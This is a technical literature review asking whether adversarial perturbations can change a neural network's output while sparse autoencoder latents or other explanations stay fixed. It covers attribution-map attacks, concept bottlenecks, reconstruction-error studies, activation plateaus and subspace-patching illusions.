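| Gradient saliency | 100% / 100% | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| CAM | 100% / 100% | 0.22 | 0.05 |
| MASK | 98% / 96% | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| RTS | 100% / 100% | 0.22 | 0.01 |

The success rates count every image whose class changed, whether or not its map stayed similar. Zhang and colleagues treat a map as plausible if its overlap with the original (the shared area divided by the combined area) exceeds 0.5. On ResNet-50, the average overlap was 0.65 for MASK and 0.93 for RTS, compared with 0.21 and 0.29 after an ordinary attack. An overlap of 0.65 is loose by the standards of a code-preserving search. Two maps that each highlight 100 pixels reach it if they have 79 pixels in common.

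Zhang and colleagues attribute their success to a gap between predictor and interpreter, meaning that the map describes only part of what determines the prediction. To test this, they chose the wrong class and the target map independently, using a random patch as the map. The class changed on 99 to 100% of images, and the resulting maps were closer to the random target than to the original map for all four interpreters. For CAM, the resulting maps differed from the target by 0.04 and from the original by 0.50.

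One proposed explanation for the gap is that each interpreter follows only one aspect of the classifier, such as its gradient or its last convolutional layer. This fits the finding that images made to preserve one interpreter's map usually failed to preserve the others'. Images made to preserve their MASK map changed the RTS map by 0.74, more than three times as much as an ordinary attack did. For SAEs, this suggests checking a successful perturbation with a second SAE trained on the same layer. If the second SAE's latents change, the first SAE missed information that the second can record.

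Boopathy, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Proper Network Interpretability Helps Adversarial Robustness in Classification*, objected that the result depends on which maps one compares. One can draw a separate map for each class, and earlier attacks preserved the map for only one. Suppose that the map for a class always sums to that class's score, as it does for CAM up to a scaling factor. Let $f_a$ and $f_b$ be the scores of the original class $a$ and the new class $b$, and let $x'$ be the altered image. A map can't change by less than its sum does, so the total change in the two maps is at least

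$$\bigl(f_a(x) - f_a(x')\bigr) + \bigl(f_b(x') - f_b(x)\bigr) = \bigl(f_a(x) - f_b(x)\bigr) + \bigl(f_b(x') - f_a(x')\bigr)$$

A successful attack puts $b$ ahead of $a$, so the last bracket is positive. The total change therefore exceeds the original lead of $a$ over $b$, whatever perturbation the attacker chooses. If $a$ starts with a score of 8 and $b$ with 3, the two maps together must change by more than 5.

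Boopathy and colleagues found that attacks that preserved only the original class's map altered the new class's map even more than an ordinary attack did. When they penalised changes in both maps, the discrepancy stayed high even as they allowed larger pixel changes. Two complete maps determine which of two classes scores higher, so at least one map must change when the answer does. An SAE's latents can stay fixed when the answer changes because the model also receives the reconstruction error.

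### Images that keep their concept predictions

Concept bottleneck models are closer to SAEs, because their explanation is part of the computation. These models first predict a list of human-chosen concepts, such as "has a striped wing", and then predict the class from that list. *Achieving Data Efficient Neural Networks with Hybrid Concept-based Models* (Opsahl and Antun, 2024) mainly proposes models that add a path that bypasses the concepts, but it also gives an algorithm for changing the predicted class while the concept predictions stay the same. Opsahl and Antun ran it on plain bottleneck models, which have no such path.

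The algorithm adds one step to PGD. At the start of each round, the search stops and fails if any concept has switched between present and absent, or stops and succeeds if the class has changed while all concepts are intact. Otherwise, the algorithm computes which way to move each pixel to make the correct class less likely. It then looks for "sensitive" concepts, whose score before conversion to a probability is within 0.1 of the switching point. If a pixel's proposed move would push a sensitive concept towards switching, the algorithm multiplies that move by a number between −1 and 0. The best value was about −0.1, which moves the pixel slightly in the opposite direction.

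Opsahl and Antun tested this on photographs of birds and on artificial images of two shapes. In the artificial images, the class is the combination of shapes, and the concepts are properties such as colour and stripes. The rates are for test images that the model originally classified correctly.

| Images | Classes | Concepts held | Success with the extra step | Success with PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
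| Birds | 200 | 112 | 57.4% | 16.2% |
| Shapes | 10 | 5 | 35.5% | 31.4% |
| Shapes | 21 | 9 | 26.6% | 22.5% |

The search fixes only whether the model predicts each concept as present, much like a fixed-support constraint. The class layer uses the underlying values, which can still change, so these successes don't show that information bypassed the concepts. For example, suppose one class's score is twice a concept's value and another's is always 1.5. If the concept's value falls from 0.9 to 0.6, the first class's score drops from 1.8 to 1.2, below the second's, although the concept counts as present both times. The same attack would be impossible in a model that rounds its concept values before predicting the class. Opsahl and Antun also trained models with rounding, which made the plain bottleneck model substantially less accurate on the birds.

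The high rate for birds is also hard to interpret. The models had learned the bird concepts badly, getting 15 or more of the 112 predictions wrong on about half of the images, so the concept values may have carried information unrelated to their labels. On the shapes, where the models learned the concepts properly, ordinary PGD changed the class without switching any concept on 22 to 31% of images, even though it made no attempt to preserve the concepts. The extra step added only about four percentage points.

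Later work has tested how robust these models are without this constraint. *Interpretable but Fragile?* (2026) reports that concept bottlenecks make classifiers more robust to geometric adversarial perturbations but more vulnerable to attacks on the concept values. This result doesn't show how often the class can change while every concept value stays fixed. In a plain bottleneck model it can't change, because the class depends only on the concept values.

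### SAE latents under ordinary adversarial images

*Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto et al., 2026) gives a reason to think that ordinary adversarial perturbations might partly bypass SAE latents. Because features overlap, pushing the activation towards one class also changes the readouts of many others. In a small artificial network, the perturbations found by projected gradient descent (PGD) had a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 with the optimum computed from these overlaps. When the network had enough dimensions to keep the classes orthogonal, none of 1,000 attempted attacks succeeded. A perturbation that combines many small overlaps could, in principle, move each SAE latent too little to cross its threshold.

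Stevinson and colleagues ran a preliminary experiment on a CLIP ViT-B/32 model, using public SAEs with 49,152 latents. They made 10,000 pairs, each containing an original image and a successfully attacked version, with a pixel perturbation limit of 0.02. They then replaced the activation at one layer with the SAE's reconstruction and measured the model's accuracy.

| Input | Layer 2 | Layer 5 | Layer 8 | Layer 11 |
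|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Original, reconstructed | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.86 |
| Attacked | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Attacked, reconstructed | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.11 |
| Random noise | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Random noise, reconstructed | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.85 |

Most attacks still work when the reconstruction replaces the activation, so they must act at least partly through the code, since an unchanged code would give the same reconstruction and the same answer. At layer 11, the model misclassifies 89% of the attacked images after reconstruction but only 14% of the originals. So for at least 75% of the pairs, the model classifies the reconstructed original correctly and the reconstructed attack incorrectly, which means the change in the code was enough to change the answer.

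The earlier layers seem to give an even higher bound, 97 to 98%, but only if the replacement covered every token. Stevinson and colleagues used SAEs trained either on the class token or on the patches, and it is unclear which tokens they replaced for these figures. If they replaced only the class token at layer 2, the attack could have passed through the untouched patches, and its continued success would not be evidence about the SAE. This problem does not arise at layer 11, the last layer, where classification uses only the class token. The drop in accuracy on original images indicates that they did replace this token.

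An attack that survives reconstruction may also act through the reconstruction error. At layer 11, the reconstruction restored the right class on 11% of attacked images, so in those cases the change in the code alone wasn't enough to cause the misclassification. Stevinson and colleagues don't report the opposite test, which would add the attacked image's error to the original image's reconstruction and show how often the error alone is enough. They compare the number of active latents, their overlap and their average strength across original, attacked and noisy images, but show the results only as histograms, so it's hard to say how far the attacks moved the code.

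Two other experiments also found that attacks on image models change the latents. One used typographic attacks, in which written text makes CLIP misclassify a picture, such as an apple with the word "train" stuck on it. *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* (2025) reports that intervening on 495 of 49,152 latents, about 1%, gave the best published defence on one of three test sets and competitive results on the other two. Accuracy on ordinary photographs fell by only 0.7 percentage points. Much of the text's effect therefore seems to depend on a small fraction of the latents. This is less surprising than it would be for an invisible perturbation, because text is common in pictures and an SAE can be expected to learn features for it.

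*Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026) covers nearly invisible image perturbations that attack Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a model that answers questions about images. The attacks activated recognisable groups of latents, and identifying attacked images reliably required at least 128 latents. The average squared reconstruction error barely differed between clean and attacked images, so there was no sign that ordinary attacks put an unusual amount of the activation into the error. The error could still have changed direction without changing length.

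None of these attacks tried to preserve the latents. An ordinary attack looks for the pixel change that alters the output most for its size, and for many images that evidently involves changing the latents. An attack constrained to keep the latents fixed might still change the output, perhaps with a larger pixel change.

### How finely single tokens move latents

The closest experiments on text are by Li and colleagues, who solved the converse problem of changing the latents while altering the text as little as possible. They replaced or appended a single token, added the words "The previous sentence is about" to the text, and compared the active latents at the last token.

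For each position, the search computes the gradient of a loss with respect to the token's embedding (the vector that represents the token at the model's input) and keeps the 300 replacement tokens that rank best by this gradient. It then runs the model and the SAE on a batch of 100 or 200 candidates, selects the best one, and repeats this for 10 to 30 rounds. This tests at most 6,000 candidates per position.

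A one-token perturbation substantially changed the set of active latents. When the goal was to change as many latents as possible, only about 20 to 30% of the original active latents remained active. When the goal was to imitate an unrelated text, the overlap with that text's active latents nearly doubled. The search could also control individual latents, switching more than 60% of the selected latents in the intended direction, and about 90% when the goal was to turn a latent off. It consistently failed only when trying to turn on the latents with the lowest values, which Li and colleagues attribute to latents that never activate on any input.

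Their control experiment is more relevant to a search for perturbations that keep the latents fixed. They had another language model write 50 versions of each text, each with one word replaced by a synonym. For five SAEs on Gemma and Llama models, 66 to 73% of the active latents stayed the same on average, so even a change that barely affects the meaning replaced about three in ten. The texts had between 5 and 30 tokens, so one word was a substantial part of the input. A synonym in a longer text might change the latents less.

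Suppose each active latent has a 0.7 probability of staying active after a synonym swap, independently of the others. With 100 active latents, the chance that all stay active is about $3 \times 10^{-16}$, so a search over 2.6 million replacements would almost certainly find no such swap. With 15 active latents, the chance is about 1 in 200. Real latents aren't independent, and some swaps disturb them much less than others, so the true chances could be far higher. Still, a text search that must preserve the whole active set looks much more feasible with a very sparse SAE, although such an SAE may leave more of the activation in its reconstruction error.

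A selected set of latents is much easier to preserve. None of the synonym swaps turned off any of the five selected latents, the ones with the highest values for each text. A search that had to keep only these latents active could therefore try every synonym without breaking its constraint. However, Li and colleagues recorded only whether each latent was on or off, so the values may have changed considerably. The search's control over single latents doesn't solve this problem, because the search was free to change all the others.

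### The missing test

No published experiment appears to have searched for an input that changes a model's output on a harmless task while holding SAE latents fixed. Zhang and colleagues held attribution maps fixed, Opsahl and Antun held thresholded concepts fixed, and the SAE studies allowed the latents to change.

An image model would be the easiest to start with, since pixels allow nearly continuous changes and public SAEs exist for CLIP. The search could use the two-part loss, with latent drift replacing the map difference and an added hinge term for the inactive latents. Projection would take a lot of compute here, because each step would need 3,200 extra backward passes, one for each of 64 active latents at each of 50 tokens. As in the activation-level experiments, the sizes of the smallest successful changes with and without the constraint would be more informative than a success rate.

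For text, the search might not need optimisation. Researchers could look through a large collection of ordinary sentences for pairs with matching codes, starting with sentences that differ by one word. If two sentences gave the same code at every relevant token and the model continued them differently, the difference would have to come from something the code omits. This would hold even if both continuations were correct, so the pair would not need to share a correct answer in the way an adversarial image is supposed to keep its correct label.

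## Measurements of how much the output depends on what the latents miss

Some researchers remove the reconstruction error, or push activations in directions chosen without regard to any latent, and record how much the output changes. These experiments are cruder than an optimised search, but they give better evidence of how much the output generally depends on what the latents miss. An optimised search looks for one favourable direction per example, so its successes don't show how much of the output's sensitivity lies outside what the latents capture in general.

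### Removing the reconstruction error

Replacing an activation $x$ with its reconstruction $\hat{x}$ removes exactly the part that the SAE missed. In 2024 Wes Gurnee did this at each layer of GPT-2 Small, over 2 million tokens, and found that it raised the KL divergence about 2 to 4.5 times as much as a random change of the same length. The gap remained when he corrected the length of the reconstruction. It also remained when he altered only one token, which rules out errors building up over the text as the cause. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) recount in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* that Gurnee called the errors pathological because they changed the output more than their size would suggest.

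How surprising this is depends on how the random vectors were drawn. Gurnee's were isotropic, meaning equally likely to point in any direction, whereas real activations vary far more along some directions than others. Suppose the output of a model with 768-dimensional activations depended on only 50 of those dimensions. An isotropic vector would have on average 6.5% of its squared length in those 50. For small changes, the KL divergence grows with the square of the perturbation, so an SAE error of the same length with 20% of its squared length in those dimensions would raise it about three times as much. The SAE would be making errors in the part of the space that the model uses, which would not be pathological.

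In a study of GPT-2's response to perturbations, Stefan Heimersheim and Jake Mendel (2024) had already replaced isotropic vectors with random activations that have the mean and covariance of real ones. They moved the original activation $x$ towards a random activation $r_1$, along $r_1 - x$. That direction contains $-x$, so a step along it also weakens everything the activation already represents, which an SAE error need not do. Daniel Lee and Stefan Heimersheim (2024) therefore used the difference between two random activations, $r_1 - r_2$, which doesn't contain $x$.

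| Baseline | Direction | Matches natural variation | Subtracts the original activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isotropic | A random vector | No | No |
| Difference | $r_1 - x$ | Yes | Yes |
| Mixture | $r_1 - r_2$ | Yes | No |

Most of the excess disappeared when the SAE error was compared with the mixture baseline scaled to the same length. At layer 6, reconstructions from SAEs of different sparsity raised the KL divergence about as much as the mixture did. At other layers they raised it sometimes more and sometimes less, which Lee and Heimersheim could not explain. Making the mixture from two real activations instead of random ones made little difference. The workshop version, *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, concludes that the errors are no longer pathologically high.

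Under the corrected comparison, the part of the activation that the SAE misses affects the output about as much as ordinary variation of the same length between activations. This is only limited reassurance, because a dictionary that left out only what doesn't affect the output would do far better than the mixture baseline. Replacing $x$ with $\hat{x}$ also doesn't necessarily keep the latents fixed, since $\hat{x}$ can re-encode to different values. The swap therefore measures what the missing part contributes to the output, and is weaker evidence of how far the output could move with the latents fixed.

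### What the error consists of

Engels and colleagues asked how much of the error one can predict from the activation itself. Using about 247,000 activations from Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models, they fitted a matrix $B$ that turns an activation into a guess at its error:

$$e = Bx + n(x)$$

The linear part $Bx$ explained between 15% and 72% of the variance in the error vector, depending on the SAE. A linear prediction of the error's squared length explained 70 to 95% of the variance in that squared length. $B$ did more than correct for the tendency of SAEs to produce reconstructions that are too short. That correction alone would make $Bx$ point along $x$, but the cosine similarity between the two was only about 0.5.

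A large linear part suggests that the SAE mostly fails to reconstruct whole subspaces. If it reconstructs nothing in some subspace, the error there equals the activation, and $B$ leaves vectors in that subspace unchanged. Directions that $B$ nearly preserves would therefore be good starting points for a code-preserving search, but they would still need to be checked against the encoder rows.

In the middle layers, for a fixed number of active latents, wider SAEs had a smaller linear part, but the remainder $n(x)$ stayed at about the same share of the activation's variance. If this trend holds, widening the dictionary will not eliminate the remainder. Engels and colleagues infer that most of the features a wider SAE would pick up are in the linear part. They also trained a new SAE on each part. The one trained on the remainder left 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for the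 linear part, and its latents were harder to interpret. A slower, more accurate way of choosing the latent values reduced the total unexplained variance by 3 to 5% but barely reduced the remainder.

Both parts affect the output. When Engels and colleagues added either one back to the reconstruction, the model recovered lost accuracy at predicting text roughly in proportion to that part's size. So the model uses at least some of the content that wider dictionaries fail to capture.

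The variance an SAE explains is a poor guide to what its latents miss. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) trained SAEs on artificial data with 3,200 known features. A BatchTopK SAE explained about 67% of the variance, yet only 3 of the true features had a close match in its dictionary. But a TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of the true features in the same setting.

A dictionary can also omit features when training has gone perfectly. Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, derives a condition that an optimal dictionary's leftovers must satisfy. Take one principal component of the errors as a missing feature, with direction $u$ of length 1, strength $s$ (shifted to average zero) and variance $\sigma^2$. For every latent $i$, with decoder direction $d_i$ of length 1,

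$$\frac{\lambda}{\sigma^2}\,\min_{z_i = 0} s \;\le\; -\,d_i \cdot u \;\le\; \frac{\lambda}{\sigma^2}\,\max_{z_i = 0} s$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the sparsity penalty, and the minimum and maximum run over the inputs on which latent $i$ is off. The condition compares a gain with a cost. Letting latent $i$ carry some of the missing feature would improve the reconstruction to the extent that the two directions align. But latent values can't be negative, so the latent would need a positive offset to follow $s$ up and down, and the penalty charges for that offset.

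If the missing feature takes the values $a$ and $-a$ equally often, regardless of whether the latent is on, the condition requires the cosine between the feature's direction and the latent's to be within $\lambda/a$ of zero. For $\lambda = 0.1$, a missing feature with $a = 1$ must be nearly orthogonal to every latent's direction. If $a = 0.2$, a cosine of 0.5 is allowed, and if $a$ is below 0.1, the feature can point in any direction. A stronger sparsity penalty therefore lets the dictionary leave out more of the weak signals.

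Hierarchical features are harder to leave out of the dictionary. If "labrador" never occurs while a "dog" latent is off, the allowed range shrinks to a single point, so an optimal dictionary has to mix some of the "labrador" direction into the "dog" latent. The features that can safely stay in the error vary widely while each latent is off, so the labels of the active latents may reveal little about them.

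Neither the condition nor the training objective depends on the model's output, so an optimal dictionary may omit a weak feature that determines the answer. Dorrell notes that the condition is necessary but not sufficient, and that it describes classical dictionary learning, which doesn't restrict the encoder, so a real SAE, whose encoder is restricted, could miss more.

### Why most directions do little

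Most sizeable perturbations that leave the latents fixed don't disturb the output, even though the latents miss so much relevant content. This is because models tolerate large changes in most directions, whether or not an SAE describes them.

Heimersheim and Mendel rotated activations at an early layer of GPT-2 Small towards random ones, keeping their length constant. The output barely changed until the rotation reached about 40 degrees, which moves an activation by 68% of its own length. They call this range an activation plateau. When they started from a random vector with a realistic mean and covariance instead of a real activation, the output began to change at once.

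Heimersheim and Mendel suggest error correction as the explanation. A model could cope with interference between features by suppressing weak readouts. A random perturbation would shift thousands of readouts slightly, and the model would suppress them all, whereas a perturbation concentrated on a few features would shift those readouts too much to be suppressed. They acknowledge that the explanation may be more mundane, for instance that GPT-2 behaves oddly on activations it never produces.

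The plateaus seem to come from training. *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (2024) found no plateaus in randomly initialised models, and the plateaus' boundaries became sharper with more training and in larger models. Moving from one prompt's activation to another's typically crossed a single boundary, although hundreds or thousands of the network's internal gates switched along the way. The plateaus' edges need not coincide with the boundaries between SAE codes.

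The output gradient is small inside a plateau, so the first-order bound is also small, even if a somewhat longer step would leave the plateau and change the answer. A failed search with a small budget is therefore especially weak evidence there that the code is complete.

Clamping latents first could make it easier to find a perturbation that changes the output. Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, replaced each active latent with another that fires about equally often and decoded the result. These synthetic activations had weaker plateaus than real ones, and imitating the cosine similarities between the latents closed only part of the gap. In their tests, the missing reconstruction error contributed little to the gap. A clamped activation is also partly synthetic, and if its plateau is weaker too, a norm limit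 that was enough to restore an answer after a clamp, as in the optimised searches on GPT-2, may be too small to change an answer from an ordinary activation.

### How many directions are inert

The estimate in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* that 86 to 94% of dimensions have no first-order effect on the output needs a large caveat, because it was inferred from the variance of activations rather than measured from the output. The paper collected activations on 200 prompts, computed their covariance, and counted the dimensions with almost no variance as inert. A direction can vary little between prompts and still strongly affect the output when something moves the activation along it. The paper acknowledges that it has not verified that the low-variance directions are the same as those with no first-order effect.

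The sample was also too small to show how many dimensions are inert. If each prompt supplied one activation, the activations from 200 prompts span at most 199 dimensions after centring, so at least 95% of the 4,096 dimensions in Llama-3.1-8B would have counted as inert regardless of the model's behaviour. The published percentages also don't match the paper's own counts. It reports 57 to 63 active dimensions out of 4,096 for Llama and 116 to 139 out of 2,048 for Qwen2.5-3B, which would make about 98.5% and 93 to 94% inert. The published percentages instead match a width of 1,000 for both models.

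A separate experiment in the same paper shows that the supposedly idle directions do affect the output. It added a second vector to a steering vector, equal in length and random except for being orthogonal to the first. Scores from classifiers that rated the generated text for traits such as formality hardly changed, but the logits moved 54% to 105% as much as they had under the steering vector itself. Whether a direction counts as inert evidently depends on how one measures the output. The estimate therefore can't tell us how many output-relevant dimensions remain once the latents are fixed, although a higher true number would only give the search more dimensions to use.

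Direct measurements use the Jacobian of later activations with respect to an earlier one. In *Shaped SAEs*, Delafrooz Noroozi, Puranik and Madhow (2026) averaged the Jacobian from layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B to the last layer over 1,000 prompts. Its singular values, which measure the strength of the response along each of 2,304 orthogonal directions, fall off rapidly. They call the strongest 1,536 directions "live" and the other 768 "quiet", but they treat the cutoff as a setting to experiment with and stress that quiet directions may still matter in some contexts. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) computed 768 exact Jacobians for individual tokens in each of four models and fitted power laws to the singular values. Because a power law declines without a natural break, any percentage of "inert" directions depends on the chosen cutoff.

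Averaging can also hide a direction's effect on individual examples. If a direction raises a later activation in half of all contexts and lowers it equally in the rest, its average effect is zero. A code-preserving search works on one example at a time, so it could still use the direction's full effect.

### The directions that matter

*Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, 2026) reports that the output's sensitivity, measured by KL divergence, differs by a factor of up to about 70 between the least and most responsive directions tested. The responsive directions include difference-of-means directions, also called contrastive directions. To make one for language, a researcher averages the activations separately on a set of English prompts and on their Mandarin translations, then subtracts one average from the other.

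In preliminary experiments on three models before the 2026 paper, perturbations along contrastive directions for language, programming language and gender took effect at much smaller sizes than perturbations along SAE decoder directions, which mostly behaved like random directions. This looked like evidence that SAEs do not find the features the model computes with.

The later paper softens this. It tests whether the model is specially sensitive to particular directions by comparing each of two directions with mixtures of them. Suppose that either direction alone ends the plateau at a perturbation of length 1. If only the overall length matters, an even mixture also ends it at length 1. If the model singles out the two directions, the mixture has to be longer. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim describe the boundary by an exponent $p$, so that the two components $a_1$ and $a_2$ of a perturbation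 end the plateau when

$$|a_1|^p + |a_2|^p = 1$$

An exponent of 2 means no special sensitivity. Across six models, the exponent was about 2.3 for contrastive directions and about 2 for random directions and principal components. In a test of 33 frequently active latents in Gemma-2-9B, SAE decoder directions gave an exponent above 2 but below that of the contrastive directions, so the model appears to respond differently to SAE directions than to random ones.

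The effect is modest. At $p = 2.3$, an even mixture of two directions has to be only about 5% longer than a pure one. Extending the formula to an even mixture of 100 equally sensitive directions gives 35%. This kind of special treatment of feature directions can't account for a 70-fold range by itself, so most of that range must come from some directions being more influential than others.

Contrastive directions may work at least partly by changing the latents. A push from English towards Mandarin, for example, would probably switch on latents for Chinese text. The difference between two averages may also combine many decoder directions, which would explain why it outperforms any single one. One test that would take little compute, and that nobody appears to have published, is to remove from the contrastive direction its components along the active encoder rows, keep the inactive latents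 below their cutoffs, and measure how much of the effect remains.

There are many code-preserving directions, but most have little effect on the output, for the same reason that most directions of any kind have little effect. A random code-preserving step would probably stay on the plateau even if the SAE had missed half of what the model uses, so random perturbations are an even weaker test than the first-order bound suggests. A search for the few directions that matter has to follow the gradient or start from good candidates, such as contrastive directions and the subspaces that the SAE reconstructs badly.

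### Whether different training reduces the missed content

End-to-end SAEs replace the usual reconstruction objective with minimising the KL divergence between the model's normal output and its output when it runs on the reconstruction. *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders* (Chen, Engels and Tegmark, 2025) compares these SAEs with ordinary TopK SAEs, both with 64 active latents, and with a third approach that adapts the model to an unchanged SAE. The table gives the lowest prediction loss, in nats per token, that each approach reached among the levels listed in the paper.

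| Model | Without an SAE | TopK SAE | End-to-end SAE | TopK SAE, adapted model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 2.48 | 2.60 | 2.57 | 2.55 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 2.55 | Above 2.73 | 2.67 | 2.70 |

On Gemma, end-to-end training removed about a quarter of the extra loss caused by the TopK SAE. Lee and Heimersheim's perturbations of GPT-2 Small similarly suggest that the errors of end-to-end SAEs, though large, affect the output comparatively little. When they moved activations along these errors, the output changed little until the perturbation reached a length of about 50, compared with a typical distance of about 82 between two activations.

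End-to-end training doesn't make SAEs resistant to a code-preserving search. The training compares outputs only at activations that text has produced. If two texts yield the same code but call for different predictions, the loss penalises the collision. A perturbed activation that no text produces never enters the loss, so the training may protect better against searches over inputs than searches over activations. Lee and Heimersheim also found that the latents of end-to-end SAEs had no more influence on the output than those of ordinary SAEs. They suspect that end-to-end training gets the output right partly by using regions of activation space that the model's activations don't normally occupy.

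Chen and colleagues froze the SAE and adapted the model instead, training small additions to its weights so that its output on the SAE's reconstruction resembled the original output. With public SAEs for Gemma models, adapting only the layers after the SAE closed 30 to 55% of the loss gap. The adapted model makes better use of the latents, but neither the original model nor the SAE has changed. Every perturbation that changed the original model's output while leaving the latents fixed therefore still does, and the latents describe the original model no more completely than before.

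Delafrooz Noroozi and colleagues projected activations onto the 1,536 directions to which the output is sensitive on average, then trained an SAE on the result. This helped slightly on a benchmark that tests how well a few latents identify concepts in text, but only when the number of latents was very small. Because the projection removes the other directions, an activation can move any distance along them without changing its latents. The output may still be sensitive to those directions on a particular example, since the Jacobian used to choose them is an average.

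Balogh (2026), in *A Symmetry-Matching Approach to Blind-Spot Reduction in Sparse Autoencoders*, comes closest to the problem, because the training penalty acts on the code's response to changes in the input. Balogh takes pairs of sentences that differ by, for example, a negation, a number or a typing error. For each pair the relative response is

$$D = \frac{\|z' - z\|}{\|z\| + \varepsilon}$$

where $z$ and $z'$ are the two codes and $\varepsilon$ is a small constant. A response of zero means that the edit left the code unchanged. The penalty is the Gini coefficient of the responses, the same measure of inequality that economists apply to incomes, so it pushes an SAE to respond about equally to all edits of one kind. Equal responses could still all be tiny, and Balogh therefore also reports the average of the weakest fifth.

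Those weakest responses rose by 0.06 to 0.13 in GPT-2, Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5, without materially worsening reconstruction of general text. For swapped numbers in Gemma 2, they roughly doubled, from 0.035 to 0.074. They also rose for 72 kinds of edit absent from the training. SAEs with a JumpReLU rule or a penalty on description length showed no such improvement, so changing the activation rule does not remove the weak responses.

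The gains on downstream tasks were smaller. In Qwen 2.5, a probe on the full activation scored 1.00 at separating negated from ordinary sentences, where 0.5 is chance. A probe on the standard SAE's code scored 0.85 and one on the new SAE's code scored 0.91, so the penalty recovered less than half of what the code had lost. At distinguishing left from right in radiology reports, the new SAE for Gemma 2 did worse than the standard one. Balogh measures how far the code moves, but not whether the model's output depends on the edit. The stronger response was also measured on sampled sentence pairs, so an optimiser might still find changes that the code misses.

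None of these studies searched for perturbations that change the model's output while the SAE latents stay fixed, so none shows whether its training method makes such perturbations harder to find. Lower prediction loss or stronger responses to a list of edits can't show this either, because both are averages over inputs that weren't chosen to exploit what the dictionary misses.

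## Whether a successful perturbation reveals real computation

A perturbation that changes a model's output while the latents stay fixed has two possible explanations. The dictionary may omit something that the model uses when it processes ordinary text, or the search may have constructed an activation that no input produces. In the second case, the change in output is weak evidence about how the model normally works.

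### The case for each reading

Later layers apply the same computation to a perturbed activation as to a natural one. If the output changes while the latents stay fixed, that computation must depend on something outside the latents. The same dependence appears in ordinary runs, where removing the reconstruction error makes the model's predictions worse. If the missing-variable reading is right, the search merely finds the directions in which this dependence is strongest.

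Che and Li give an example that uses only values from natural runs. They asked Gemma 2 2B questions that referred to something either by its common name ("Battlefield Play4Free") or by a rare alias ("BFP4F"). Accuracy was 11.2 percentage points higher with the common name. Copying the whole activation at the name's last token from the common-name prompt into the alias prompt raised accuracy by 10.6 points, but copying only the value of a latent for familiar names lowered it by 0.2 points. The useful information was in the activation but not in that latent. Other latents may have carried it, so the experiment doesn't show that it was absent from the whole dictionary.

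Researchers who edit latents also can't easily dismiss a counterexample for being artificial, because clamping a latent produces an artificial activation too.

The argument for the artificial-state reading is that training shaped the later layers only on activations that text produces, so a gradient search with hundreds or thousands of free directions can find states those layers were never trained to handle. Che and Li varied a latent for unfamiliar names and measured how often the model declined to give a substantive answer to questions about obscure things. Setting the latent near the top of its natural range raised this share by only 1.5 points, which could be chance. Setting it higher than any value they had observed, with the same layer, token and questions, raised the share by 12.0 points. A norm budget limits the total length of a perturbation, but it doesn't keep the movement along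 each direction within its natural range.

### The subspace-patching illusion

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that an edit can succeed by combining a direction that the network ignores with one that it never normally uses. Their example is a network that turns an input $x$ into three hidden numbers and then an output:

$$h = (x,\ 0,\ x), \qquad y = 2h_2 + h_3$$

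The output always equals the input. It does not depend on $h_1$, and $h_3$ carries the signal. The second number, $h_2$, is dormant, meaning that it is zero for every input but would affect the output if it were nonzero.

Subspace patching runs the network on one input but replaces the activation's component along a chosen direction with the component from another input. The table shows the result of running the network on 1 and patching from 5.

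| Direction patched | Patched activation | Output |
|---|---|---|
| $h_1$, ignored | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| $h_2$, dormant | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| $h_1$ and $h_2$ equally | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |
| $h_3$, carries the signal | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |

The two natural activations differ along the combined direction only because of $h_1$. But the patch moves the activation along the whole direction, so it adds 2 to both $h_1$ and $h_2$. The change in $h_1$ doesn't affect the output, but the change in $h_2$ raises it by 4. The patch works as well as the one along $h_3$, although the network never uses $h_2$ to process an input.

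Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 Small on the two-name task. They studied the layer 8 MLP (the part of the layer that processes each token separately), which earlier work had found to contribute little to this task. The MLP maps 3,072 hidden activations to 768 outputs, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the hidden activations have no effect on its output. They used gradient descent to find a direction that lowered the correct name's lead by 46.7% when patched between prompts with the names in opposite order. After they removed the component that doesn't affect the output, the direction lowered the lead by only 13.5%. Patching all 3,072 activations slightly increased the lead. They then repeated the search on an MLP with random weights, adding the resulting change to the real MLP's output, and found a direction with an even larger effect, so the search can evidently succeed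 even if the MLP has learned nothing about names.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They think these directions reflect how a network distributes information, and point out that natural activations normally vary along ignored directions too. They also show that removing the ignored component can make a good direction appear to fail. In the small network, $h_3$ splits into an ignored part, (0, −0.4, 0.8), and a relevant part, (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching with the relevant part alone raises the output from 1 to 1.8 instead of 5.

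That figure depends on leaving the relevant part at its reduced length. The same calculation for the combined direction gives 2.6, so the test would favour the direction that Makelov and colleagues call illusory. Rescaling the relevant part to length 1, as ordinary patching requires, gives exactly 5 for both directions. Wu and colleagues expected rescaling to make the loss larger, but it removes the loss. The test can't separate the two directions either way, because this network's output depends on only one direction in the hidden space. The test is more informative in GPT-2, where the MLP's output depends on up to 768 directions.

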